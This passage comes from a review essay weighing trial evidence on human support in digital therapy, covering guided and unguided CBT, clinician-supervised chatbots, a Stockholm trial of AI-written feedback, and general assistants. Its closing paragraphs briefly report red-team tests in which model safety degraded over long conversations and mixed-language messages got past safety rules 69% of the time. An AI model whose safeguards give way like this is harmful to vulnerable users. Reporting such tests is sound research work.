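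The same analysis suggests that contact with a person before treatment matters. When participants first had an interview, a referral or other contact, the level of support made no significant difference. Without such contact, therapist support beat every other level by 0.32 to 0.68. Only 38 trials were in that group, but their participants started treatment much as people usually start using a chatbot, by downloading it without speaking to anyone.

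### Does the supporter need to be a therapist?

The people who support patients through digital therapy probably don't need to be clinicians, at least when the depression isn't severe. In Karyotaki and colleagues' trials, supporters ranged from trained lay people to psychology students and licensed therapists, and the results for these groups largely overlapped. An earlier meta-analysis of 31 trials that compared forms of guidance directly also found no link between supporters' qualifications and how well the treatment worked. *Coach-Facilitated Web-Based Therapy Compared With Information About Web-Based Resources* questions whether advanced training adds any benefit, citing a trial in which young adults did no better with a clinician than with an unguided course.

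Lay supporters in such trials are trained in the program and often have a clinician to consult, so these findings don't mean that anyone could do the job without preparation. The trials also provide little evidence about patients in crisis, where experience is more likely to matter.

### Support only when people ask for it

A service can save staff time by letting people ask for help instead of contacting everyone each week. *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in 99 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder. The researchers ran the trial in 2009, 14 years before publishing it. Everyone got the same nine-module course. Fifty people received feedback from their own clinician on a fixed day each week, and the other 49 could message the clinicians whenever they wanted.

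People offered on-demand support rarely used it. They sent an average of 0.44 messages during the whole treatment, compared with 15 in the scheduled group. Clinicians spent 14 minutes a week on each person in the scheduled group and 0.6 minutes on each person in the on-demand group. At those rates, a clinician with 20 hours a week could look after about 85 people with scheduled support or 2,000 with on-demand support.

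Social anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 144, fell by 21 points with scheduled support and 22 points with on-demand support, but the trial was too small to show that the two work equally well. The interval for the difference over nine weeks runs from about 10 points in favour of on-demand support to 9 points against it, so on-demand support could still produce two fifths less improvement than scheduled support. The on-demand group also happened to start 11 points higher, and people with higher starting scores improved faster in this trial, which may have made on-demand support look more effective than it was.

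Scheduled support kept people more active. They completed an average of 7.1 of the nine modules, compared with 5.8 in the on-demand group, and 98% answered the final questionnaires, compared with 86%. Human involvement in the on-demand group also went beyond help on request. Everyone had a diagnostic interview by telephone before the original trial and sent a therapist a short summary after each module.

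Other trials have had similar findings. Käll and colleagues cite studies in routine care where on-demand and scheduled support had similar results for depression and anxiety. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive*, a trial of a stress app for students, 60.5% of those who could chat with a coach did so at least once, mostly about organization or technical problems. Students with access to a coach did not have significantly better results than those without.

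The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of the staff time that scheduled guidance takes. Fourteen minutes a week for nine weeks is about two hours per person. If symptoms halve in 48% of people with guidance and 37% without it, as in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, a service must guide about nine people, which takes 19 hours, for one more to improve that much. The same calculation gives 30 hours for people with moderate depression and 14 for those with moderately severe depression. These estimates are only approximate because the weekly times come from a trial of social anxiety, but the difference between them is a reason a service might reserve its supporters for people with worse symptoms.

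Another option is to reserve phone calls for people who are likely to quit. *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* cites an earlier study by the same team in which regular calls helped patients at risk of dropping out.

### A course with nobody behind it

A program can still work well without human support. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (2025) reports two trials of Alena, an app that delivers CBT for social anxiety in modules without a therapist. One trial included 102 young women and lasted six weeks, and the other included 248 men and women and lasted eight weeks. Both compared the app with a waitlist.

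In the smaller trial, social anxiety scores fell by 9.8 points with the app and 4.1 on the waitlist, an effect size of 0.47. In the larger trial, they fell by 12.9 and 7.5 points, an effect size of 0.42. Adverse events were about equally common with the app and on the waitlist, at 13% and 16% in the smaller trial and 16% and 17% in the larger one. Half of the users completed at least 91% of the program in the smaller trial and at least 85% in the larger one, far more than users of unguided courses usually complete.

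The two trials found nearly the same result, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the participants were online volunteers who reported their own symptoms, and waitlist comparisons have the weaknesses discussed earlier. A coach might have improved the results further, but neither trial tested a guided version of Alena.

Unguided courses have modest effects. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 37 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.31 for depression, the same as Sohn and colleagues found for chatbots. The two sets of trials differ too much for a precise comparison, and few of the chatbots ran on current models. Still, these averages show no sign that conversation with a chatbot has made up for the lack of human support.

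### Coaches for most, clinicians for some

In *Integrated system of digital therapy and clinician care for perinatal depression* (June 2026), Wolitzky-Taylor, Richards and colleagues tested a whole service built on these ideas. They recruited 166 women with symptoms of depression from obstetric clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. All were in late pregnancy or had given birth within the past six months.

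The service, called STAND, offered two kinds of care. One was online CBT with a coach. The other was individual CBT with psychology doctoral students, plus medication from psychiatry residents if necessary. Women with severe depression or suicidal thoughts went straight to the clinicians. The others started online and answered questions about their symptoms every week. Those who scored as severe twice in a row moved to a clinician. If an answer suggested suicide risk, an automatic alert went out and an outside service tried to reach the woman within 24 hours.

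The comparison group saw psychiatry residents, who offered supportive conversation and medication. This was much better care than most women with perinatal depression get. In this group, 76% of the women who started treatment received medication, compared with 11% in STAND. Of the 66 women who started STAND, 50 had the online course with a coach and 16 had clinical care.

Depression improved about equally in the two groups, although Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues had expected STAND to work better. After 26 weeks, depression was 0.06 standard deviations worse in the STAND group, with an interval from 0.20 better to 0.32 worse. This makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out that STAND was slightly worse. Among participants who answered at the end, 62% of the STAND group and 68% of the psychiatric group had clearly improved.

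The paper makes a stronger claim, that the two treatments were equivalent, but its test looks far too easy to pass. It seems to compare weekly rates of change of 0.04 and 0.05 standard deviations against a margin of 1. The anxiety results passed the same test even though anxiety was significantly worse in the STAND group at 26 weeks, by 0.30 standard deviations. *Study protocol* (2024) listed anxiety as a primary outcome, but the final paper treats it as secondary.

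Only 87 of the 166 women had a final score on the main depression measure. Depression clearly worsened and became severe in three women in STAND and one in the psychiatric group, which is too few to compare. Four women in STAND reported suicidal intentions, but only that group was asked about suicide every week, so the trial can't show whether such thoughts were more common there.

Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues offered weekly video coaching sessions that typically lasted 45 minutes, and women attended an average of 6.8, or about five hours in total. The comparison group averaged 3.9 psychiatric visits. STAND may therefore save scarce psychiatrists' time without saving staff time overall. The trial can't show what the coaches added, because nobody took the online course without a coach.

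### Why would a person help, and could a chatbot do the same?

One explanation is that people do the exercises because someone will notice if they don't. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a review in which 72% of people completed courses with a therapist's guidance, 65% with administrative support and 26% with no support. The administrators gave no therapy, so most of the difference in completion probably came from having somebody there. In the Swedish trial, however, scheduled support clearly increased activity but did not clearly reduce symptoms any further.

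A chatbot can send reminders and ask how yesterday's exercise went, but users may not care about disappointing it. One of the Wysa patients found its reminders easy to ignore. Still, the advantage of human guidance may be small. In the meta-analysis of 31 trials, human guidance reduced symptoms by 0.11 standard deviations more than automated guidance.

A supporter can also correct a patient's mistakes in the exercises. For example, a patient asked to write a fairer version of "I am worthless" might write "I am only worthless at work", and a workbook can't correct that. According to *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults*, guidance helps patients who get stuck on the material. Giving this kind of feedback is probably the part of a supporter's job that a generative chatbot could take over most easily, since it can read what the patient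 wrote and reply at once. Researchers have begun to test AI-written feedback. However, a chatbot can also make mistakes, and a patient who has misunderstood an exercise will have trouble spotting them.

The third explanation is the alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals. People can form something like it with software, as users of Therabot and the Swedish chatbots did, but it is less clear that this helps them recover. *Behind the Scenes* describes the evidence on alliance and similar factors in internet CBT as mixed, even when the supporter is human.

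Supporters can also change the treatment, which none of these explanations covers. STAND's software could score a questionnaire and raise an alert, but people had to find the woman, judge the danger and prescribe medication. Three women moved from the online course to a clinician because they had become more depressed or suicidal. A chatbot used alone could have recommended that move, but it would have had no clinician to refer them to.

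## Does a supervised chatbot do better than one used alone?

Nobody has yet shown whether a chatbot works better with a clinician involved than on its own. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot, assigning a clinician to a random half, and comparing symptoms and harms at the end. No published trial seems to have done this with a generative chatbot. Two small trials made a similar comparison with older chatbots. Neither found a clear advantage for human support, but both could easily have missed one.

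### Two small trials with older chatbots

The closest match is an insomnia trial from Hong Kong. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, randomized 129 adults to five versions of an app. Four contained the same CBT course, with six video lessons, a sleep diary and a sleep schedule that the app adjusted every week. Three of these also had a rule-based chatbot, which quizzed people on the lessons, helped them set goals and asked what had gone wrong when they missed one.

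In one chatbot group, trainee clinical psychologists phoned participants up to three times, for 20 to 30 minutes each. In another, undergraduate interns made the calls and could offer only encouragement and technical help. Insomnia scores range from 0 to 28, and higher scores mean worse insomnia.

| Group | People | Lessons completed (of 6) | Insomnia at the start | Insomnia after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
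| Course, chatbot and therapist calls | 25 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| Course, chatbot and intern calls | 27 | 3.4 | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| Course and chatbot | 26 | 2.7 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Course only | 21 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| Sleep advice and diary | 30 | Different lessons | 16.3 | 13.2 |

People who got calls completed more of the course than people who used the chatbot alone, but their insomnia improved by about the same amount. The calls lowered insomnia scores by an estimated 0.3 points. Judging by the *p* value, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the calls could have had no effect or lowered scores by nearly 3 points.

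Four weeks later, people who had received calls were less tired and had fewer habits that keep insomnia going, such as cancelling plans to save energy. These two differences came from 18 tests of human support against the chatbot alone, and chance would produce about one such result. Chan and colleagues also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so the therapists had fewer opportunities to do something that the app couldn't.

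*Assessing the Impact of Conversational Artificial Intelligence in the Treatment of Stress* (Danieli, Ciulli and colleagues, 2022) reports the other trial, which tested a chatbot called TEO in Italy on workers over 55 with stress and mild to moderate anxiety. TEO asks users about an upsetting event, what they believed about it and what followed, then checks in the next day. One group used TEO alone for eight weeks. A second used TEO and had remote CBT with a therapist, who received the week's conversations before each session. A third had therapy without TEO, and a fourth was on a waiting list.

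On a scale from 0 to 40, stress fell from 22.4 to 11.6 with TEO and a therapist, and from 21.5 to 14.0 with TEO alone. The drop was about 3 points larger with a therapist, but the analysis included only 12 people in that group and 8 in the other, so the margin of error is more than 7 points. The groups did not differ significantly after treatment or three months later.

The researchers also moved two people after randomization, one from the TEO group and one from the waitlist, because concerns about their mental health meant they needed a therapist. They referred others elsewhere and excluded them from the analysis. These decisions were responsible, but they removed the people for whom supervision might have mattered most.

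Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis compared trials of chatbots with and without human assistance. Chatbots with human assistance had a smaller effect, by 0.39 standard deviations, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison provides almost no evidence about clinicians, because the reviewers coded only three of the pooled trials as having human assistance, and two of those were English-speaking courses in China. They also coded Therabot as having no human assistance, although staff checked its replies.

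### The Stockholm trial

A larger trial tested whether AI could take over a therapist's task of giving written feedback on homework. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, published in October 2026, describes 263 Swedish adults who took part in a nine-week online course or waited for it. In four of the six groups, participants handed in homework and got written feedback about once a week. The researchers varied whether AI or a therapist wrote the feedback and what they told participants about the writer.

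After treatment, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | People | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with a psychologist's approval | AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI, with a psychologist's approval | Human | 44 | 35 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
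| Nobody (course only) | | 44 | |
| Nobody (waitlist) | | 43 | |

Ten psychology students in their final semester and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. The AI feedback came from OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the software drew on the course manual, the participant's weekly symptom scores and their earlier homework and messages. A licensed psychologist had to approve each message before the participant saw it.

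The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), which runs from 0 to 68. Average scores fell from 39.9 to 28.2 with AI feedback and from 40.4 to 24.2 with human feedback. But only 48 of the 88 people in each pair of groups answered the final questionnaire.

The researchers' main analysis, a mixed model that included the weekly scores of people who later stopped answering, found a gap of 1.15 points in favour of human feedback. Another analysis, which included only people who finished and adjusted for their starting scores, put the gap at 3.12 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) gives the final scores as about 28 and 26. The second figure doesn't match the observed average of 24.2 and may come from the model.

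The mixed model assumes that scores are missing at random, and with 45% of final scores missing, a lot depends on that.

### Was the AI feedback as good?

A trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments hasn't shown that they are equally good, because a small trial often misses real differences. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss in effectiveness they would accept in exchange for the new treatment's advantages. They can call the new treatment non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the treatments lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

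The Stockholm margin was 0.30 standard deviations. Starting SPIN scores had a standard deviation of 11.07, so the margin in points was

$$0.30 \times 11.07 = 3.32$$

The trial did not establish that AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback. The interval for the difference runs from 3.62 points in favour of AI feedback to 5.91 points against it, and 5.91 exceeds the non-inferiority margin of 3.32. AI feedback could therefore be slightly better than human feedback, equally good or clearly worse. The 1.15-point gap and the gap between 28 and 26 in the university's announcement are both smaller than the margin, but the test uses the interval.

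The researchers also estimated a 79% chance that the true difference between the two kinds of feedback is within 3.32 points, a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than that. By this calculation, AI feedback is probably good enough.

The trial was inconclusive partly because it stopped early. ISRCTN lists a target of 480 people. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, a trial of that size would have had a more than 85% chance of establishing non-inferiority, but with 263 people the chance was only 50 to 60%.

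The researchers registered the trial on 9 April 2026, about seven months after they began recruiting and in the month they stopped. They describe the margin as pre-specified, and they may well have chosen it at the start, but a registry entry made that late can't confirm it. The trial's leader, Per Carlbring, has received honoraria from OpenAI within the past three years, though the researchers state plainly in the paper that they did not establish non-inferiority.

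### Did the feedback help at all?

People who took the course without feedback ended with an average SPIN score of 24.4, compared with 26.2 across the four feedback groups. After adjustment, feedback appeared to make scores 0.96 points worse, with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse. The researchers had expected feedback to improve scores by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5 points, just outside that interval. The result is shaky because only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered at the end.

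If feedback had no effect in this course, even useless AI feedback would have matched human feedback. A non-inferiority trial therefore needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. According to the paper, it is uncertain whether this trial had it. That uncertainty would have remained even if the AI feedback had met the non-inferiority margin.

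The course itself clearly helped. People in the five treatment groups ended 13.6 points better than those on the waitlist (interval 9.3 to 18.0), a very large effect (*d* = 1.23).

The same three researchers also worked on the trial of CBT and psychodynamic chatbots for social anxiety. Those chatbots beat the waitlist by only 2 to 3 points on the same questionnaire, judging by changes in score. People in the Stockholm course did as well without feedback from anyone, so the psychologist probably doesn't explain the difference between the trials. The course was more than twice as long and had people practise facing feared situations. 
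Waitlist scores also fell by 6.6 points in four weeks in the chatbot trial, while *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* found almost no change on its waitlist in nine weeks.

What participants were told about who wrote their feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to their bond with the writer. Before the trial, 74% of those screened had rated the treatment as more credible with a human giving feedback. However, the deception only partly worked. The ratings in the table show that people who got AI feedback and were told it was human still leaned towards thinking it was AI. The trial can't show what would happen if they were sure a person was writing to them.

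### What does a psychologist's approval add?

The psychologist who checked the AI feedback didn't change any of the messages. This suggests the drafts were good, but there were too few messages to show that the check is unnecessary. At one message a week for nine weeks, 88 people would have received about 800, and the actual number was lower because many dropped out. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 800 messages is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.4%.

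For comparison, Therabot's staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. At that rate, 800 messages would contain an average of 0.4 bad ones, so a reviewer would most likely see none. Review could therefore be unnecessary for nearly every message and still occasionally prevent serious harm.

The result also depends on how carefully the psychologist read the drafts. AI feedback is usually fluent, and a psychologist who has approved hundreds of good drafts may start to skim. Researchers could test this by adding a few deliberately flawed drafts to the queue and counting how many the psychologist catches.

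A psychologist who reads a patient's homework every week may also notice that the patient is getting worse, even if the AI's reply needs no correction. In the Stockholm trial, 11 people reported suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire on negative effects, although the trial had excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide.

A psychologist approved every AI message in this trial, so it can't show what approval adds. That would have required another group whose AI feedback went out unchecked. Carlbring told the university that the study "did not test AI operating entirely on its own".

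The strongest argument for the arrangement is that it could save time. Stockholm University's *The CHAI Study* reports that therapists spend about 15 minutes a week on feedback for each patient. If checking a draft took five minutes, a psychologist could support three times as many people. But checking whether the feedback fits the homework requires reading the homework too, which limits the saving.

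### Automated feedback without a reviewer

A Japanese trial reported in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested automated feedback that no clinician checked. It randomized 1,187 adults to a six-week CBT course with the feedback, the same course without it, or a waitlist. Each week of the course, participants watched a 15-minute video and did a written exercise in cognitive restructuring.

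In the feedback version, an animated character responded to what people wrote. It could express sympathy, with a matching facial expression, or point out a mistake, such as entering a feeling where the exercise asked for a thought. In the other version, the character looked neutral and said things like "Uh-huh". Participants knew only that the course used "the latest technology", so expectations should have been similar in both groups.

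| | With feedback | Without feedback | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at the start | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| PHQ-9 at week 7 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| PHQ-9 three months later | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Attended at least three of six sessions | 47% | 40% | |

Feedback kept more people in the course but did not reduce depression. The trial was large enough to make a benefit of even one PHQ-9 point unlikely. But the comparison has the same weakness as the Stockholm one, because neither version of the course was significantly better than the waitlist. Feedback can't add much to a course that has little effect, and many participants started with only mild symptoms.

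So and colleagues give more weight to an analysis of people who had at least mild symptoms and, in the course groups, attended three or more sessions. Three months after the course, the share scoring at least 10 on the PHQ-9 was 15 percentage points lower with feedback than on the waitlist. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), and at week 7 the same kind of analysis had favoured the course without feedback. Like the similar analysis in the Woebot trial with new mothers, it excluded dropouts only from the treated groups.

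The researchers also conclude that sympathy kept people in the course, because those who received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of continuing. But people presumably had to do the first exercise to get such a message, and those who do the first exercise are more likely to do the second.

This system was not a generative chatbot. Its developer, NEC Solution Innovators, trained it on 28,718 records from earlier users, and the trial probably dates from about 2015, judging by its ethics approval number (20150807). A current language model could respond far more specifically to what someone wrote. In both this trial and the one in Hong Kong, support led people to do more of the course but did not clearly improve their health, so better attendance is not enough to show that a hybrid works as treatment.

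### Chatbots added to therapy

Some services already combine generative chatbots with clinicians, but the best-known studies of these services were not randomized. They also mostly examine whether a chatbot improves therapy rather than whether a therapist's involvement makes a chatbot work better.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study at a Romanian university. Nineteen students with mild to moderate symptoms began four weekly group sessions, and between sessions they could talk to a CBT chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 17 who finished, anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell by 3 points on average. Depression and social anxiety did not improve significantly.

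The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the sessions, the chatbot or the passage of time. The chatbot may have played a small part, since students were active on a median of 23 days but exchanged a median of only 15 messages in total, so they can't have written anything on many of those days. Students rated the chatbot very easy to use. Tulbure and colleagues saw no harmful exchanges, but 17 people are far too few to establish safety. The researchers present the study as preparation for a randomized trial.

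In England, an NHS study followed 244 patients in CBT for depression or anxiety who could use the Limbic Care app for exercises between sessions. Zhang and colleagues list it as observational, so patients who used the app may have been more motivated, or their services may have differed in other ways. A study of the hybrid program from ieso, another company that provides therapy in British services, was not randomized either.

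Such studies can show that patients and staff will accept a hybrid and that it runs without obvious trouble. They are weak evidence that it works better than a chatbot alone, because none of them randomly assigned a group to use only the chatbot.

### The people behind "standalone" chatbots

Comparing hybrids with the trials of chatbots used alone is also difficult because people were working behind the scenes in several of those trials.

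| Chatbot | Human involvement during the study |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff read its replies afterwards and contacted users about inappropriate ones |
| Kai | Clinicians reviewed messages that software had flagged, and a support team was on call day and night |
| Wysa, NHS patients | Staff reviewed alerts, and researchers phoned participants after three weeks |
| Spring Health's chatbot | A clinician read flagged conversations within two hours |
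| Mindsurf | Users could contact a therapist through the app, and four did |

Mindsurf came closest to standalone use. The researchers couldn't read the conversations, and there is no good evidence that staff monitored them. Four women out of nearly a thousand can't have affected the average. Mindsurf's results are therefore probably the best guide to how a purpose-built chatbot performs without a clinician.

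For Therabot, monitoring probably explains only part of the benefit. Staff stepped in 28 times. Even if each intervention had reached a different user and lowered that person's depression score by an extra 5 points, the average across 106 users would have fallen by only 1.3 points, compared with Therabot's 3.5-point advantage over the waitlist. But users may have been more open or tried harder if they knew staff were reading. The trial can't measure that effect because everyone with Therabot had the same monitoring.

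Monitoring matters more for safety, because a company that releases the same chatbot without the staff is offering something that the trial didn't test.

The overlap also makes supervision harder to evaluate. If staff monitor the "chatbot alone" group for emergencies, a trial can show what coaching or therapy adds to monitoring, but not what monitoring itself adds. Researchers have a good reason to accept this limitation, since leaving distressed participants unmonitored would be hard to justify.

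### How many people would a proper trial need?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between a supervised chatbot and the same chatbot used alone, with the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. The table converts *d* to PHQ-9 points using the ten-week standard deviation from the Ash pilot.

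| Difference (*d*) | PHQ-9 points | People per group | If 20% don't answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 698 | 873 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 393 | 492 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 175 | 219 |

A difference of 0.3 is probably optimistic. In internet CBT for depression, guidance by a person added about 0.15, and a chatbot may already do some of what a supporter does. If researchers adjust for starting scores, and these have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores, the trial needs about a quarter fewer participants.

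The existing trials are tiny by this standard. In the Hong Kong trial, 44 people who received calls and 19 who used only the chatbot answered the questionnaires after treatment. With so few people, the difference would have to be almost 0.8 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Mindsurf's researchers randomized 1,964 women and kept 82% for six months, so a trial of the necessary size is feasible, although supervising hundreds of participants would make it much more expensive.

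A health service may instead want to know whether it can safely leave out the clinician, which calls for a non-inferiority trial. If the two versions are equally effective, a margin of 0.3 again requires 175 people per group. But in pooled trials, the whole benefit of chatbots for depression was roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so a chatbot used alone could lose most or all of that benefit and still count as non-inferior. A margin of 0.15 would be more defensible but would require about 700 people per group.

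## What do the trials imply for general assistants?

General assistants may relieve depression a little over a few weeks, but the direct evidence is one small trial of ChatGPT in which more than a third of the participants didn't answer the final questionnaires. Two much larger trials of the same model looked at loneliness and well-being, and neither showed a clear benefit. None of the three trials could have detected a rare harm, and even a harm too rare for any trial to detect could affect thousands of users.

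### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

In late 2024 and early 2025, Kuta and colleagues recruited 185 English-speaking adults, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment. Some came through Instagram advertisements, others through a well-being app whose parent company also owns ChatMind, the therapy chatbot in the trial.

One group had three sessions a week with ChatMind for three weeks. ChatMind asks what the problem is and what the person hopes for, then helps them find a small next step, an approach called solution-focused therapy. A second group talked to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes. The researchers told this group to treat it like an AI therapist and discuss whatever was bothering them. The third group only answered questionnaires and agreed not to use chatbots for psychological help.

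The table shows how much more one group changed than another, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers favour the chatbot named first, except for well-being, where higher scores are better.

| Measure | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.6) | −2.5 (−4.6 to −0.3) | −0.2 (−2.6 to 2.2) |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (0 to 20) | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.7) | −0.5 (−2.3 to 1.2) | −0.6 (−2.3 to 1.1) |
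| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.0 (−4.4 to 0.4) | −1.4 (−3.7 to 0.9) | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.7) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | 0.6 (−1.4 to 2.6) | 1.0 (−0.9 to 2.9) | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) |

PHQ-9 scores fell about 2.5 points further with either chatbot than without one. That is at the upper end of what the meta-analyses found for therapy chatbots, but below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The ChatGPT result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance or corrected it for multiple testing, and the second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit.

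The trial was too small to show that ChatMind and ChatGPT work equally well, although that is its best estimate. The interval for the difference in PHQ-9 scores runs from 2.6 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.2 points in favour of ChatGPT, and a difference at either end would be about as large as the whole benefit of having a chatbot. By the formula in the previous section, showing that ChatGPT is no more than 0.2 standard deviations (about 1.1 points) worse would take roughly 390 people in each group. This trial had final answers from 28 people with ChatMind and 36 with ChatGPT.

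Of the 147 people in the analysis, 92 answered at the end, which means 55 dropped out, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 76. Others may have dropped out before the first questionnaire. According to the abstract, the researchers randomized all 185 people, which would put about 62 in each group, but the analysis includes 60 people with ChatGPT, 44 with ChatMind and 43 without a chatbot. If the abstract is right, almost nobody left the ChatGPT group before the first questionnaire, while each of the other groups lost about 18 people, and those who stayed may not have been comparable. According to the methods section, however, the researchers randomized only the 147, in which case chance could explain the uneven groups.

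### Loneliness and personal advice

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the 981-person trial cited earlier as evidence about dependence. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and paid them $100, according to the companion report *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

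On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season could be the cause.

They also report that people who used a voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. The differences were tiny, apparently no more than 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed, so adjusting for time compares typical voice users with unusually keen typists. This partly undoes the balance between groups that randomization created.

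*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 British adults each had a single conversation with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies. Some of the researchers have worked at Limbic, which makes Limbic Care.

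Participants who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later the difference had disappeared. About 95% of participants answered the follow-up, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit from the advice. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety.

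Most people said they had followed the model's advice, including about 76% of those who discussed a problem and 60% of those who discussed hobbies. The share who followed it stayed above 60% even when the advice had serious consequences. A well-informed assistant could therefore do some good, but a bad suggestion is also more dangerous if most people follow it.

These results don't contradict the trial by Kuta and colleagues, because the comparisons were different. If any friendly conversation with an AI lifts people's mood, ChatGPT would beat having no chatbot, but talking about problems would not beat talking about hobbies. It is also possible that one 20-minute conversation does little and nine conversations do more.

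Another possibility is that people mainly enjoy the warmth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomized comparison of AI that tried to build a relationship with the user and AI that avoided doing so. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations with the relationship-building AI. This advantage shrank over time, and their psychological and social health did not improve.

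### Do results from therapy chatbots carry over?

General assistants and therapy chatbots often run on the same models. Flourish and the Swedish chatbots for social anxiety use publicly available models with added instructions, a treatment plan or safety checks. A general model can therefore probably deliver a CBT exercise, but it is less certain that it will do so without being told to.

A general assistant mostly does what the user asks. Someone with low mood might want an exercise, but might equally want agreement that their friends are all against them. How the user writes also matters. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models in three forms: a clinician's note, a relative's description and a message from the person concerned. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, and gave everyone else simpler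 advice with more caveats. The patients' messages also contained slang and spelling mistakes, so the models may have reacted to the style as well as the person's role. But real users differ in both, and trial participants don't represent all of them.

Users of general assistants differ from most trial samples. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) examined conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada. A quarter of them (195) scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, the usual threshold for moderate depression. These were paid volunteers from a research website, so the share among all users could be higher or lower. A general assistant can't screen out people with serious symptoms as a trial does, because most users never fill in a questionnaire.

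Conversations outside trials can also go on much longer. The 766 users had donated an average of 244 conversations each, on all subjects, while Kuta and colleagues asked for nine. Long conversations may be riskier. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 27 models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 during a conversation. The testers were trying to make the models break their rules, which few people seeking support would do, so safety probably declines less in ordinary conversations.

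In another test cited in the paper, attempts to get around models' safety rules succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the messages mixed languages, as many bilingual people do. But nearly all the trials of generative chatbots used one language and recruited in one country.

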